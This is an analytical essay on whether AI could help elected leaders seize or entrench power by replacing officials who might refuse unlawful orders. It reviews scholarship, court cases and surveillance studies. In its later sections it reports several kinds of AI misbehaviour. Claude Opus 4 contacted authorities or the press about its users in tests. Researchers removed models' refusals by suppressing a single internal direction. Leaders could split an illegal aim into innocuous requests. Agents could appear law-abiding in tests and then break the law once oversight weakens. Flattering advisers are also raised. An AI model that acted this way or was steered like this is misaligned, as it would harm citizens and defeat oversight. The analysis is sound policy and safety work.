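Someone with administrator access can also change a system's instructions without telling the people who use it. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the US Education Department rewrote employees' automatic email replies without their consent, so that the employees themselves appeared to blame Democratic senators. A judge ruled in November that this violated their freedom of speech. The employees could read the altered replies, but people who use an AI system may not be able to see its standing instructions. If an agency rewrites those instructions and keeps no copies of past versions,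 an auditor who arrives after the election may find only the harmless version that officials have since restored.

#### A hypothetical benefits tool

Suppose a welfare ministry has an AI tool that finds households entitled to a heating subsidy they have not claimed and writes to them. A million households qualify, spread evenly over 100 districts, and the ministry can afford 100,000 letters. Before an election, an aide to the president asks for a few changes.

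| Setting | Authorised version | Redirected version |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tool looks | All 100 districts | The ten closest districts |
| Who comes first | The poorest households | Every eligible household |
| What the letter says | "You may qualify for help with heating" | "The president has secured help for you" |
| When it goes out | At the start of winter | Two weeks before the vote |

If the poorest households are also spread evenly, the authorised version sends 10,000 of the 100,000 letters to the ten closest districts, while the redirected version sends all of them there. If 30 percent of recipients apply, 30,000 households rather than 3,000 get the subsidy in those districts.

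The model, database and eligibility rules stay the same. A technician adds one filter, removes the ranking by income, edits a sentence and changes a date, which might take ten minutes. Every letter still goes to someone who qualifies, so no recipient has a reason to complain, and the poorer households elsewhere don't know they missed anything.

The ministry could say that it chose districts where few people had claimed the subsidy. An auditor could test this by comparing the chosen districts with others where equally few people had claimed it. If the tool skipped those that the president's party was certain to win or lose, the ministry's explanation would be hard to believe. But the auditor would need the list of districts and the date someone added the filter.

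## Replacing officials with AI that obeys the leader

The aide who redirects the benefits tool still needs a technician to add the filter, and the technician could refuse or call a reporter. Several scholars argue that AI could free leaders from depending on such people:

1. A leader needs many people to carry out orders.
2. Some of them refuse, delay or leak.
3. AI could do much of their work.
4. Someone could build that AI to obey the leader.
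5. A leader who replaced officials with it would therefore escape one of the main checks on a power grab.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a president might replace officials with obedient AI in a civilian government. In its scenario, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and some officials resign, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI systems anyway, and the courts allow it under pressure.

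Davidson and colleagues don't think AI will be this obedient by default, because they expect public pressure for systems that follow the law. But leaders have an obvious reason to want loyal systems, and designers will struggle to specify what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or a pandemic could also reduce scrutiny. Their report is about AI that surpasses top human experts, but much office work doesn't require AI that advanced.

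The resignations in this scenario help the president, who no longer has to dismiss those officials. But the president still needs other people to buy the systems, connect them to the records and hand over the work. Officials who want to stop the replacement therefore have to act before it is complete.

O'Keefe and colleagues explain why AI might obey orders that an official would refuse. US law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute those who follow illegal orders, and many officials have their own moral or political commitments. AI has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone builds in a substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect fewer leaks, because developers will have to design government AI to keep secrets. Insiders helped expose the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but an official planning something similar could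 give the work to AI instead. It may also be harder to prove who was responsible. If an AI agent hacks a rival politician's email, investigators may find nothing that links it to the government.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre as a case of officials restraining a leader. On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Cox had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would protect the investigation, resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The third in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

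The two refusals delayed Cox's dismissal by only a few hours, but the publicity badly hurt Nixon. Protest telegrams flooded Washington, and members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions within days. Three days after the dismissals, Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings Cox wanted. His government soon appointed another special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who won a Supreme Court case for more recordings in July 1974. Nixon resigned about two weeks later. The refusals mattered because others could act on them, including a Congress that the opposing party controlled.

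A similar case began in February 2025, when the Justice Department told prosecutors in Manhattan to drop a corruption case against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, saying it interfered with his work on immigration and crime. Danielle Sassoon, the acting head of the office, and several other prosecutors resigned before one agreed to sign the request to dismiss the case. The department wanted to be able to charge Adams again, but the judge dismissed the case permanently so that the mayor would not govern under the threat of new charges.

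Both orders needed only one willing official with the right authority, and a president can usually find one. If each official has a 50 percent chance of refusing, a president who can ask three in turn will find someone willing seven times out of eight.

Refusal is a bigger obstacle when an operation needs many people at once. Suppose 20 people must take part, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or leaking. The chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. If AI does the work of 17 of them, that chance falls to 14 percent. These figures are invented and assume that people decide independently, but one refusal may encourage others.

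AI would have been little use to Nixon when he wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, because he needed someone with the legal power to do it. The argument that AI removes people's chance to refuse orders applies better to work that many people do under one official's authority, such as searching files, drafting notices and deciding claims.

### How often officials obey anyway

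Officials already carry out many bad orders, so replacing them with obedient software may change less than the argument suggests. Nixon's tax commissioner locked the list of McGovern supporters in a safe, but a unit of the same agency kept files on activist groups for four years. In Turkey, ministries and other public bodies supplied the data for the navy's scoring system when asked in writing.

But refusal can matter even if it is rare. A few officers delayed the helicopters and troops in Seoul, even though most of the police and soldiers obeyed orders. A leader who expects even one refusal or leak may also decide not to give the order, and such decisions leave no evidence.

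Fear of retaliation can weaken this check even without AI. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent of US federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In a 2024 survey, 72 percent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The questions differed slightly, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer the later survey, but these factors probably don't explain the whole drop.

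### The president's power to dismiss

Unitary executive theory is the US constitutional doctrine that the president must control the whole executive branch. Its supporters start from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to "a President". They infer that anyone who exercises this power does so on the president's behalf, and that the president must be able to dismiss them.

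On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court adopted much of this theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officers who exercise the president's power stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officers.

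The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention a general power of removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they also asked what would happen to civil servants, many of whom exercise some executive power.

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' legal protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the government had failed to let her argue her case.

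Most people who might refuse an illegal order are career staff, and *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can protect them from dismissal. Some are "inferior officers", who have significant authority but work under a more senior official. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress could limit the dismissal of such officers. Bednar thinks *Slaughter* applies only to the heads of agencies, but warns that its broad language about the president's "subordinates" invites further dismissals.

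Two district judges have since sided with dismissed officials. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that in July Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* still protected Mary Comans, the former finance chief of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. On 26 October, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, was unlawful and reinstated her (ABC News, *Judge reinstates Maurene Comey after ruling her firing unlawful*, 2026). Officials had dismissed her by email, citing Article II, although the law requires notice, a chance to respond and a reason connected with her work. She says they acted because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director and an opponent of Trump.

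Dismissed employees must normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board before they can go to court, and the president can now dismiss the board's members at will. In March the board upheld the dismissal of two immigration judges on the ground that Article II allowed it. Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reports that a full federal appeals court agreed to review that decision. An employee deciding whether to refuse an order therefore has to consider that they could face a long case that begins before a board the president controls.

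### Rozenshtein's cognitive proxy

A president who could dismiss every federal employee would still be unable to supervise them all. Rozenshtein argues that this practical problem has limited presidents more than the law has. Even a diligent president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and officials decide everything else. He proposes that a "cognitive proxy", an AI system that applies a president's preferences to decisions the president never sees, could fill the gap. It would work like this:

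1. Staff collect the president's speeches, executive orders, policy statements and social media posts, and give recent ones more weight.
2. Engineers train a model on them to predict what the president would want.
3. Agencies run their memos, meeting agendas and recommendations through the model to check that they match.
4. When the president has never considered an issue, the model infers an answer. It might judge a rule on wetland permits by the president's energy policy.
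5. White House staff regularly show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it according to the president's reactions.

Rozenshtein describes two versions of this in an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials could be required to consult an AI model before they act, or the model could decide cases itself. He says it would already be fairly easy to have a model score every asylum application, and to set it to reject or accept nearly everyone.

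The argument that AI removes officials' chance to refuse an order is much stronger when the model decides cases than when it advises officials. An official who has to consult the model can still object, resign or show a journalist what it recommended. If the model decides the case, the people who wrote its instructions may be the only ones who see them.

The fifth step would also give the president less control than it seems to. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year. If 2 percent of the decisions are not what the president would have wanted, about 20 of those will appear in the sample, enough to roughly estimate the error rate. But if an aide quietly changes the instructions for one office and this alters 500 decisions, the president has about a 39 percent chance of seeing even one of them. The aides who write the instructions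 and pick the sample could therefore pursue their own aims in the president's name.

### DiNapoli's presidential model

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) thinks the larger change will come from sending information up to the president. He expects presidents to have one powerful AI system of their own to advise them directly on their hardest decisions. In his example, John F. Kennedy hears from his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis and then asks the system to assess the options.

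The president would use a single interface connected to several agents. Each might cover a department, such as Defense or the Treasury, or do one job, such as writing briefings or looking for flaws in a plan. Keeping the agents' data separate would stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others and make mistakes easier to trace.

DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a system. Most rules on government AI are executive orders or agency directives, which do not bind the president. The Constitution would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require staff to keep the president's questions and the answers. Congress could also make keeping those records a condition of funding. It is harder to say whether a president who simply accepts the system's advice has given away decisions that the Constitution reserves for the president.

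DiNapoli calls the presidential model inevitable, partly because business leaders already use AI this way. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI advice. SAP sells AI to businesses, and executives' survey answers are weak evidence of what presidents will do.

Rozenshtein's system does more than a private AI adviser to remove the check that officials provide by refusing orders, because even a president with a brilliant adviser still needs people to carry out decisions. But the adviser could replace the lawyers and cabinet members who would have said that a plan was illegal or would fail. DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government. This could make a self-coup attempt more likely but less likely to succeed, because the president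 might act with too little support.

### Slow agencies and unreliable models

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that governments are "famously slow and clumsy" at adopting software and will probably stay behind private companies. Jack Goldsmith told Rozenshtein in December 2025 that he was very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it could not do so across the whole government, but replied that the presidency is already so strong that even a 10 percent increase in its power would matter.

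AI agents can now handle much longer tasks, so the main delays come from contracts, old databases and staff. These can hold up a government-wide system for years, but they do much less to delay the automation of a single office. A leader could start with the few offices where an official's refusal would most hinder a power grab. Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

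Simple software can already reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. Melanie Krause, the acting head of the IRS, resigned after the agency agreed to share addresses with ICE, but the agency then matched the records by computer. If clerks had looked up each address by hand, many more people could have noticed that ICE's requests were incomplete.

Jack Goldsmith also doubted that a model could predict what a president wants. In September 2025 US forces struck a boat that the government said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, then struck it again. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Rozenshtein replied that Trump's preferences are unstable, so a human adviser might have guessed wrong too. He thinks a model would be most useful for routine decisions that senior appointees have no time to examine, and that it only has to predict better than the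 officials it replaces.

An AI model that replaces many officials may repeat the same mistake in every agency on the same day, whereas the officials would have made different ones. If thousands of people wrongly lose a benefit at once, reporters and lawyers are likely to notice, even if no official leaks anything. Errors would therefore sometimes expose an abuse, but only after people had been harmed.

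### Whether AI models refuse unlawful orders

An AI model could also refuse. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. It reasons that such seizures have needed the cooperation of many people, and that replacing those people with AI could remove the check their refusal provides.

The evidence on how models behave is mixed. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues let participants tell a human or a language model to cheat for them, for example by misreporting dice rolls or taxable income. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Warnings reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and the stakes were small, so the experiments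 do not show how a current model would respond to an order to jail an opponent.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had gone beyond refusing in artificial tests. When given access to email and told to act boldly, it sometimes contacted the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing by its users. Anthropic did not present this behavior as a feature for customers. The tests show that AI will not necessarily keep a leader's secrets, which gives governments a reason to ask suppliers for models that will.

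Governments may not use the same versions of AI models as the public. Anthropic said in June 2025 that the models it had built for US national security agencies "refuse less" when they handle classified information. That is sensible for analysts who need secret reports summarised, and it does not mean that the models accept illegal orders. But Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so outsiders cannot assume that a specialised version follows the same rules. Researchers do not appear to have published any test of how the versions used by civilian agencies respond to plainly unlawful official orders.

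A government that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can also remove the model's refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that a single pattern of internal activity controlled refusal in each. When they suppressed that pattern, the models answered harmful requests they had previously declined and lost little of their other ability. The 13 included versions of Llama 2, the model that DOGE reportedly used to sort federal employees' emails. Newer models may resist this method, but whoever holds a model's files can also retrain it.

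If the supplier runs the model, the government can't alter it as easily. The government can still change suppliers, as the Trump administration did when it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software.

Leaders can also avoid giving an order that sounds illegal by splitting the work into separate requests. They could request a list of charities that missed a filing deadline, then the names of their largest donors, then draft audit letters. Each is an ordinary task for a tax agency, and only someone who knows that the charities all support the opposition would see a reason to object. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI usually has less information than people do about the situation around it, and that officials could feed it false information. The officers in Seoul could learn from their phones that the president had sent troops against parliament, but a model given only the donor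 list has no similar way to learn what the list is for.

### Whether voters are entitled to an obedient bureaucracy

Jack Goldsmith asks why replacing officials with AI that obeys the president is necessarily bad. He sees no reason to compare it to dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. This is a serious challenge to the argument from lost refusal, which treats every lost chance for officials to refuse as a harm. Officials can also use delay to block lawful policies that voters chose. An AI system that issued permits promptly under a new president's rules would give elections more effect on policy.

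Rozenshtein replies that the argument depends heavily on the condition "constrained by law," which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders whoever gives them, is still mostly a proposal. He also asks supporters of a powerful president to imagine the same system in the hands of the other party. In his view, the president, Congress and the civil service together represent the public better than the president does alone.

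In the asylum example, a president who won election by promising to admit fewer people may appoint stricter officials and propose a stricter law. That mandate does not cover setting a model to reject nearly every applicant, because the model would turn away people who are entitled to asylum under existing law, and voters also elected the Congress that passed that law.

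## Evidence on whether state AI helps leaders stay in power

The argument that AI could replace unwilling officials rests mostly on hypothetical examples. Researchers have tested narrower claims, mainly by studying facial recognition and internet censorship in countries where voters cannot remove the government. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI makes an elected leader more likely to attempt a self-coup, more likely to succeed, or able to rule longer afterwards.

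### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), concerns Chinese local police. It compares about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies, signed from 2013 to 2019, with 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020.

When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area smaller than a province and larger than a county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. It is hard to tell whether the systems work, because police buy them where they expect trouble.

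The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather. Some weather makes local unrest more likely on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, and the weather doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Where police already had more AI, the same weather led to less unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI bought together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

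Prefectures did not buy AI at random, so those that bought a lot may also have been better governed or more repressive in other ways. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against the idea that any capable local government would have got the same result. The main estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

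Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new officers worked at desks. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI lets a government control people with fewer staff. It doesn't show that the remaining officers became less able to refuse an order.

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest in prefectures, not how long any leader stayed in power, and their data end before governments had useful language models. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

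### Which countries buy surveillance AI

Chinese companies also sell these systems abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased the chance of a deal that year by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. This pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

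Elections also became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. The researchers do not think the imports caused this. They suggest that a government tightening its control buys AI and makes elections less fair at the same time. Purchases of American systems during unrest were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in fairness, which supports that explanation.

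Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If these six democracies had been spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have included one or none of them about 11 percent of the time. The difference is therefore suggestive at best, and the governments that bought the most may already have been harder to remove.

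### Digital repression and how long autocracies last

Research on digital repression looks more directly at whether leaders stay in power, but most of it isn't about AI. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) used expert ratings of how far governments monitor, censor or shut down social media and the internet. The study covered dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, when 41 regimes collapsed.

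When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by slightly more than one standard deviation, the chance of any protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. After Cambodia's disputed 2013 election, the government briefly blocked Facebook, set up a team to monitor the internet and gained more power over telecommunications companies. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government had also used force against the protesters, so it is hard to isolate the effect of digital repression.

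The results on survival are mixed. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships with more digital repression were less likely to collapse, by about 1.3 percentage points a year against a baseline of 3.7 percent. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a regime's chance of lasting ten years would rise from about 69 to 78 percent. However, the result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When they followed the same regimes over time, increases in digital repression had almost no effect on the risk of collapse. This second comparison is more informative, because the differences between regimes may arise from secure regimes having more money and time to spend on censorship.

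Torture and political killings tended to rise along with digital repression, perhaps because surveillance helped governments find their opponents. A government that uses surveillance this way still needs people to make the arrests.

Whether AI helps a leader stay in power may also depend on who threatens the leader. Software that prevents protests would do little to stop generals who want to remove their leader. Between 2001 and 2017, protests brought down 23 percent of the dictatorships that fell, and coups only 9 percent. Yet Yoo and Moon (2025) write in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* that insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, and that earlier research has paid too little attention to how leaders use digital tools against elite rivals. Both can be true, because a party or army may replace its leader without the regime collapsing.

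Governments that have the technology for covert digital repression may not rely on it. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (Daminov, 2024) compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones rarely used such repression, while some less advanced ones used it much more often.

### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

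Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, dispute the idea that AI gives rulers reliable control. They argue that any system for predicting dissent must either flag many innocent people or miss real opponents. The same arithmetic applies to loyalty screening. They add that citizens learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and that local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

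China's Covid health code decided whether people could travel or enter public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the Covid restrictions. The government detained some of the protesters and soon abandoned many of the restrictions.

In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many continued to defy it. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

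Both cases show that a government with extensive surveillance can still face mass protests. Surveillance may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how large the protests would have been without it. The cases are also compatible with *AI-tocracy*, in which AI weakened the effect of conditions that lead to local unrest but did not prevent unrest altogether. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI is good at identifying people whose faces are already on file, which is most useful to a government after a protest.

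Counting protests may also miss part of the effect. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) argues that digital tools help rulers mostly by keeping opposition groups from growing. A group that never forms holds no protests to count, but it might not have formed even without surveillance.

### Six systems compared

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from conception to current use. It looked for features that could help a government escape oversight, monitor people or repress opponents.

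| System | Where and for what | Some of what the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, reading number plates | Police must log a reason for each search, but often enter vague ones |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain, finding suspects | Procedures vary, and police have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | Tests wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city ended the project |
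| Lavender | Gaza, recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target; Israel's military says they verify targets against legal criteria |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, combining records for the police | It targets Uyghurs, and simple rules rather than machine learning decide whom to detain |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, paying by face | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests |

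The researchers had expected the features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Several of the worst outcomes did not depend on advanced AI. State systems can also drift from their stated purpose, as Sfera did after the city introduced it to make paying fares easier.

Sania and colleagues also argue that fragmented systems can escape oversight. Few people can veto the use of a centralised system, but it is usually clear who runs it. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and the customers who buy them, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data. Informal data sharing lets federal agencies get around state limits. The company cannot detect abuse by users, and each party can blame another when something goes wrong.

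That argument relies largely on one system. Fragmentation could also obstruct a leader, because thousands of owners and police departments can refuse to cooperate. But their refusals offer little protection if one willing officer can search the whole network.

The comparison does not measure whether any of the systems kept a leader in power. The researchers chose the six cases partly because enough public information existed, and they looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work. They found some enabling features in every case, which is unsurprising given this approach. Voters in Britain and the United States have replaced governments while police were using two of these systems, so such features alone do not protect incumbents.

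### Why elected leaders may be different

Elected leaders usually lose power through elections, term limits or their own parties. Preventing protests helps them only if protests would otherwise have stopped them, as they stopped Blaise Compaoré from extending his rule in Burkina Faso. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, facial recognition might have identified the people in the Seoul crowd later, but it would not have brought the helicopters carrying troops to the National Assembly any sooner.

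An elected leader can also lose votes if journalists expose surveillance, and courts may forbid it. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), similarly argues that AI's political effects depend on a country's institutions and civil society. In the study of surveillance imports, mature democracies that bought Chinese AI during unrest showed no consistent decline in the fairness of their elections.

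But the effect could be larger in a democracy. A dictator may gain little from another way to watch people who are already afraid, whereas an elected leader may be facing an opposition that has never had to hide. Studies so far can't settle this. Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies, although a leader in a weak democracy may still have courts and rivals to overcome. No study has tested the use of language models to replace officials, which is central to the argument that AI removes officials' chance to refuse orders.

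### More attempts, more successes or longer rule

AI could increase the number of self-coup attempts, the share that succeed, or the time leaders spend in power afterwards. If 80 percent of attempts already succeed, as the higher published estimates suggest, raising the success rate alone could increase the number of successful self-coups by at most a quarter. Doubling the number of attempts at the same success rate would double the number of successes.

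The table starts from 100 attempts and an invented average of eight further years in power.

| Scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Completed self-coups | Average years afterwards | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 80% | 80 | 8 | 640 |
| Every attempt succeeds | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Twice as many attempts, equally successful | 200 | 80% | 160 | 8 | 1,280 |
| Twice as many attempts, but only 40% of the extra ones succeed | 200 | 60% | 120 | 8 | 960 |
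| Leaders stay half as long again | 100 | 80% | 80 | 12 | 960 |

The fourth scenario is quite plausible, because the leaders who now hold back are mostly those who expect to fail. If AI made some of them confident enough to try, the success rate would fall while the number of completed self-coups rose by half, so the lower rate would be little reassurance.

The limit of a quarter depends on the estimate that 80 percent of self-coup attempts succeed. If Pion-Berlin and colleagues' lower figure for democracies, four in nine, is closer to the truth, a perfect success rate would more than double the number of completed self-coups, a larger increase than doubling the number of attempts would produce.

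Each effect would require different data:

- **More attempts.** Researchers would need to count attempts per year of elected leaders' time in office, and compare leaders who control powerful state AI with similar leaders who do not. Court records and testimony about abandoned plans would also help.
- **More successes.** They would need to know what AI did in each attempt, which officials refused, and whether the army and ruling party already supported the leader. Otherwise they might credit AI with a victory that the generals had made certain.
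- **Longer rule.** They would need the date on which each system came into use, followed by yearly records of whether the leader stayed in office and how those who left lost power. Following the same leaders before and after, as Frantz and colleagues did with regimes, would be better than comparing leaders who have AI with those who don't.

Self-coups are rare, so evidence on whether AI helps them succeed will accumulate slowly. Based on Chin and Wright's figures, elected leaders attempted about 15 in the latest decade. If the true success rate were still 80 percent, 14 consecutive attempts would all succeed about 4 percent of the time, so even moderate evidence that the rate had risen would require roughly nine years of unbroken success. Researchers could learn sooner from smaller events, such as how often officials refuse unlawful orders before and after an agency automates their work,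 but only if someone outside the agency can see the orders.

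## Rules and designs meant to prevent misuse

Rules on government AI have not yet been tested against a self-coup, so there is no evidence of how well the proposed safeguards would work in one. They can still be assessed by who would enforce them, which is often someone who works for the leader, sells to the government or belongs to the leader's party.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use AI agents designed to serve their users loyally but refuse to take illegal actions for them. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following agent would have to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

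Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car, into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this translation is no longer necessary, because language models can already read statutes and court decisions. An agent could look up the law that applies, notice when it changes, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents.

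*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives priority to AI agents in government, partly because lawsuits are a weak deterrent there. A company whose AI breaks the law may have to compensate the victims, but legal immunities often protect officials and the state. The safeguard therefore has to work before the agent acts. The paper calls it essential to verify that agents will obey the law, "even when instructed not to", before giving them government power.

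If the agency that buys an AI agent also tests whether it follows the law, a leader can tell the agency to approve one that would break the law on orders. Even an honest test covers only the version tested, and the government could retrain the model afterwards. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent may also appear to comply during tests and then break the law once oversight weakens.

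Law-following AI would also do more against a self-coup than against executive aggrandizement. If Yoon's commanders had asked such an agent to help remove legislators from the National Assembly, it should have refused, because South Korea's constitution gives the president no power over the legislature. But it would have had little reason to refuse to draft Hungary's Fundamental Law in 2011, since Fidesz had the votes to pass it. In Bolivia and El Salvador, constitutional courts approved each president's candidacy, so an agent that followed their rulings would have helped him run.

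### When government lawyers approve an order

A leader who cannot change the law may find lawyers to reinterpret it. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. In August 2002 it advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA waterboarded detainees while that opinion was in force. Jack Goldsmith, then the office's head, withdrew the opinion in 2004.

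A law-following AI agent in 2002 would have found a statute that banned torture, an Office of Legal Counsel opinion that the statute did not cover the planned interrogations, and no court ruling on the question. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the office or the legal effect of its opinions needs reform to stop biased advice from approving harmful uses of AI.

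When government lawyers approve a disputed order, an AI agent could obey, refuse, or pause while someone outside the executive reviews the order. Suppose the lawyers approve 100 such orders, and courts would eventually find 20 of them illegal. Suppose also that the agent judges each order correctly 80 percent of the time, while the outside reviewer is always right.

| What the agent does | Illegal orders it carries out | Legal orders it blocks | Legal orders it delays |
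|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the lawyers | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses if it thinks an order is illegal | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Pauses for review if it thinks an order is illegal | 4 | 0 | 16 |

If the agent obeys, whoever appoints the lawyers makes the decision. If it refuses, it blocks most of the illegal orders but also 16 legal policies of an elected government. Pausing blocks just as many illegal orders and only delays the legal policies, so it is the best of the three options if a reviewer exists.

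In the United States, courts usually do not review a government order unless someone it harms finds out about it and sues. Federal courts decide only real disputes between parties and do not give advice, so an agency could not simply ask a judge whether an order is lawful. Congress would have to create a body to review orders without a lawsuit. The nearest model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where judges consider surveillance applications in secret. They hear mainly from the government and refuse very few applications outright.

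Pausing can also be dangerous, for instance during a cyberattack on a power grid. A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The agent could follow the lawyers' advice when officials can easily undo the action, and pause when they can't or when the order targets an opposition party, a court or an election. If an order is clearly illegal, as Yoon's decree banning the Assembly's activities was, the agent should refuse it no matter what the lawyers advise. A leader would then try to make harmful orders look urgent or reversible, so someone other than the leader has to decide which orders really are.

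### Developers' rules on illegitimate power

AI companies also write their own rules. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, points out that under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power fairly or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. It should also consider whether courts, elections and other checks still apply to them, and whether they act openly.

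These criteria go further than the law, so Claude might use them to object to a formally legal step that entrenches a government, such as TISZA's retroactive limit on how long legislators may serve. But then a company's model would be taking a position on a question on which Hungarian lawyers disagree.

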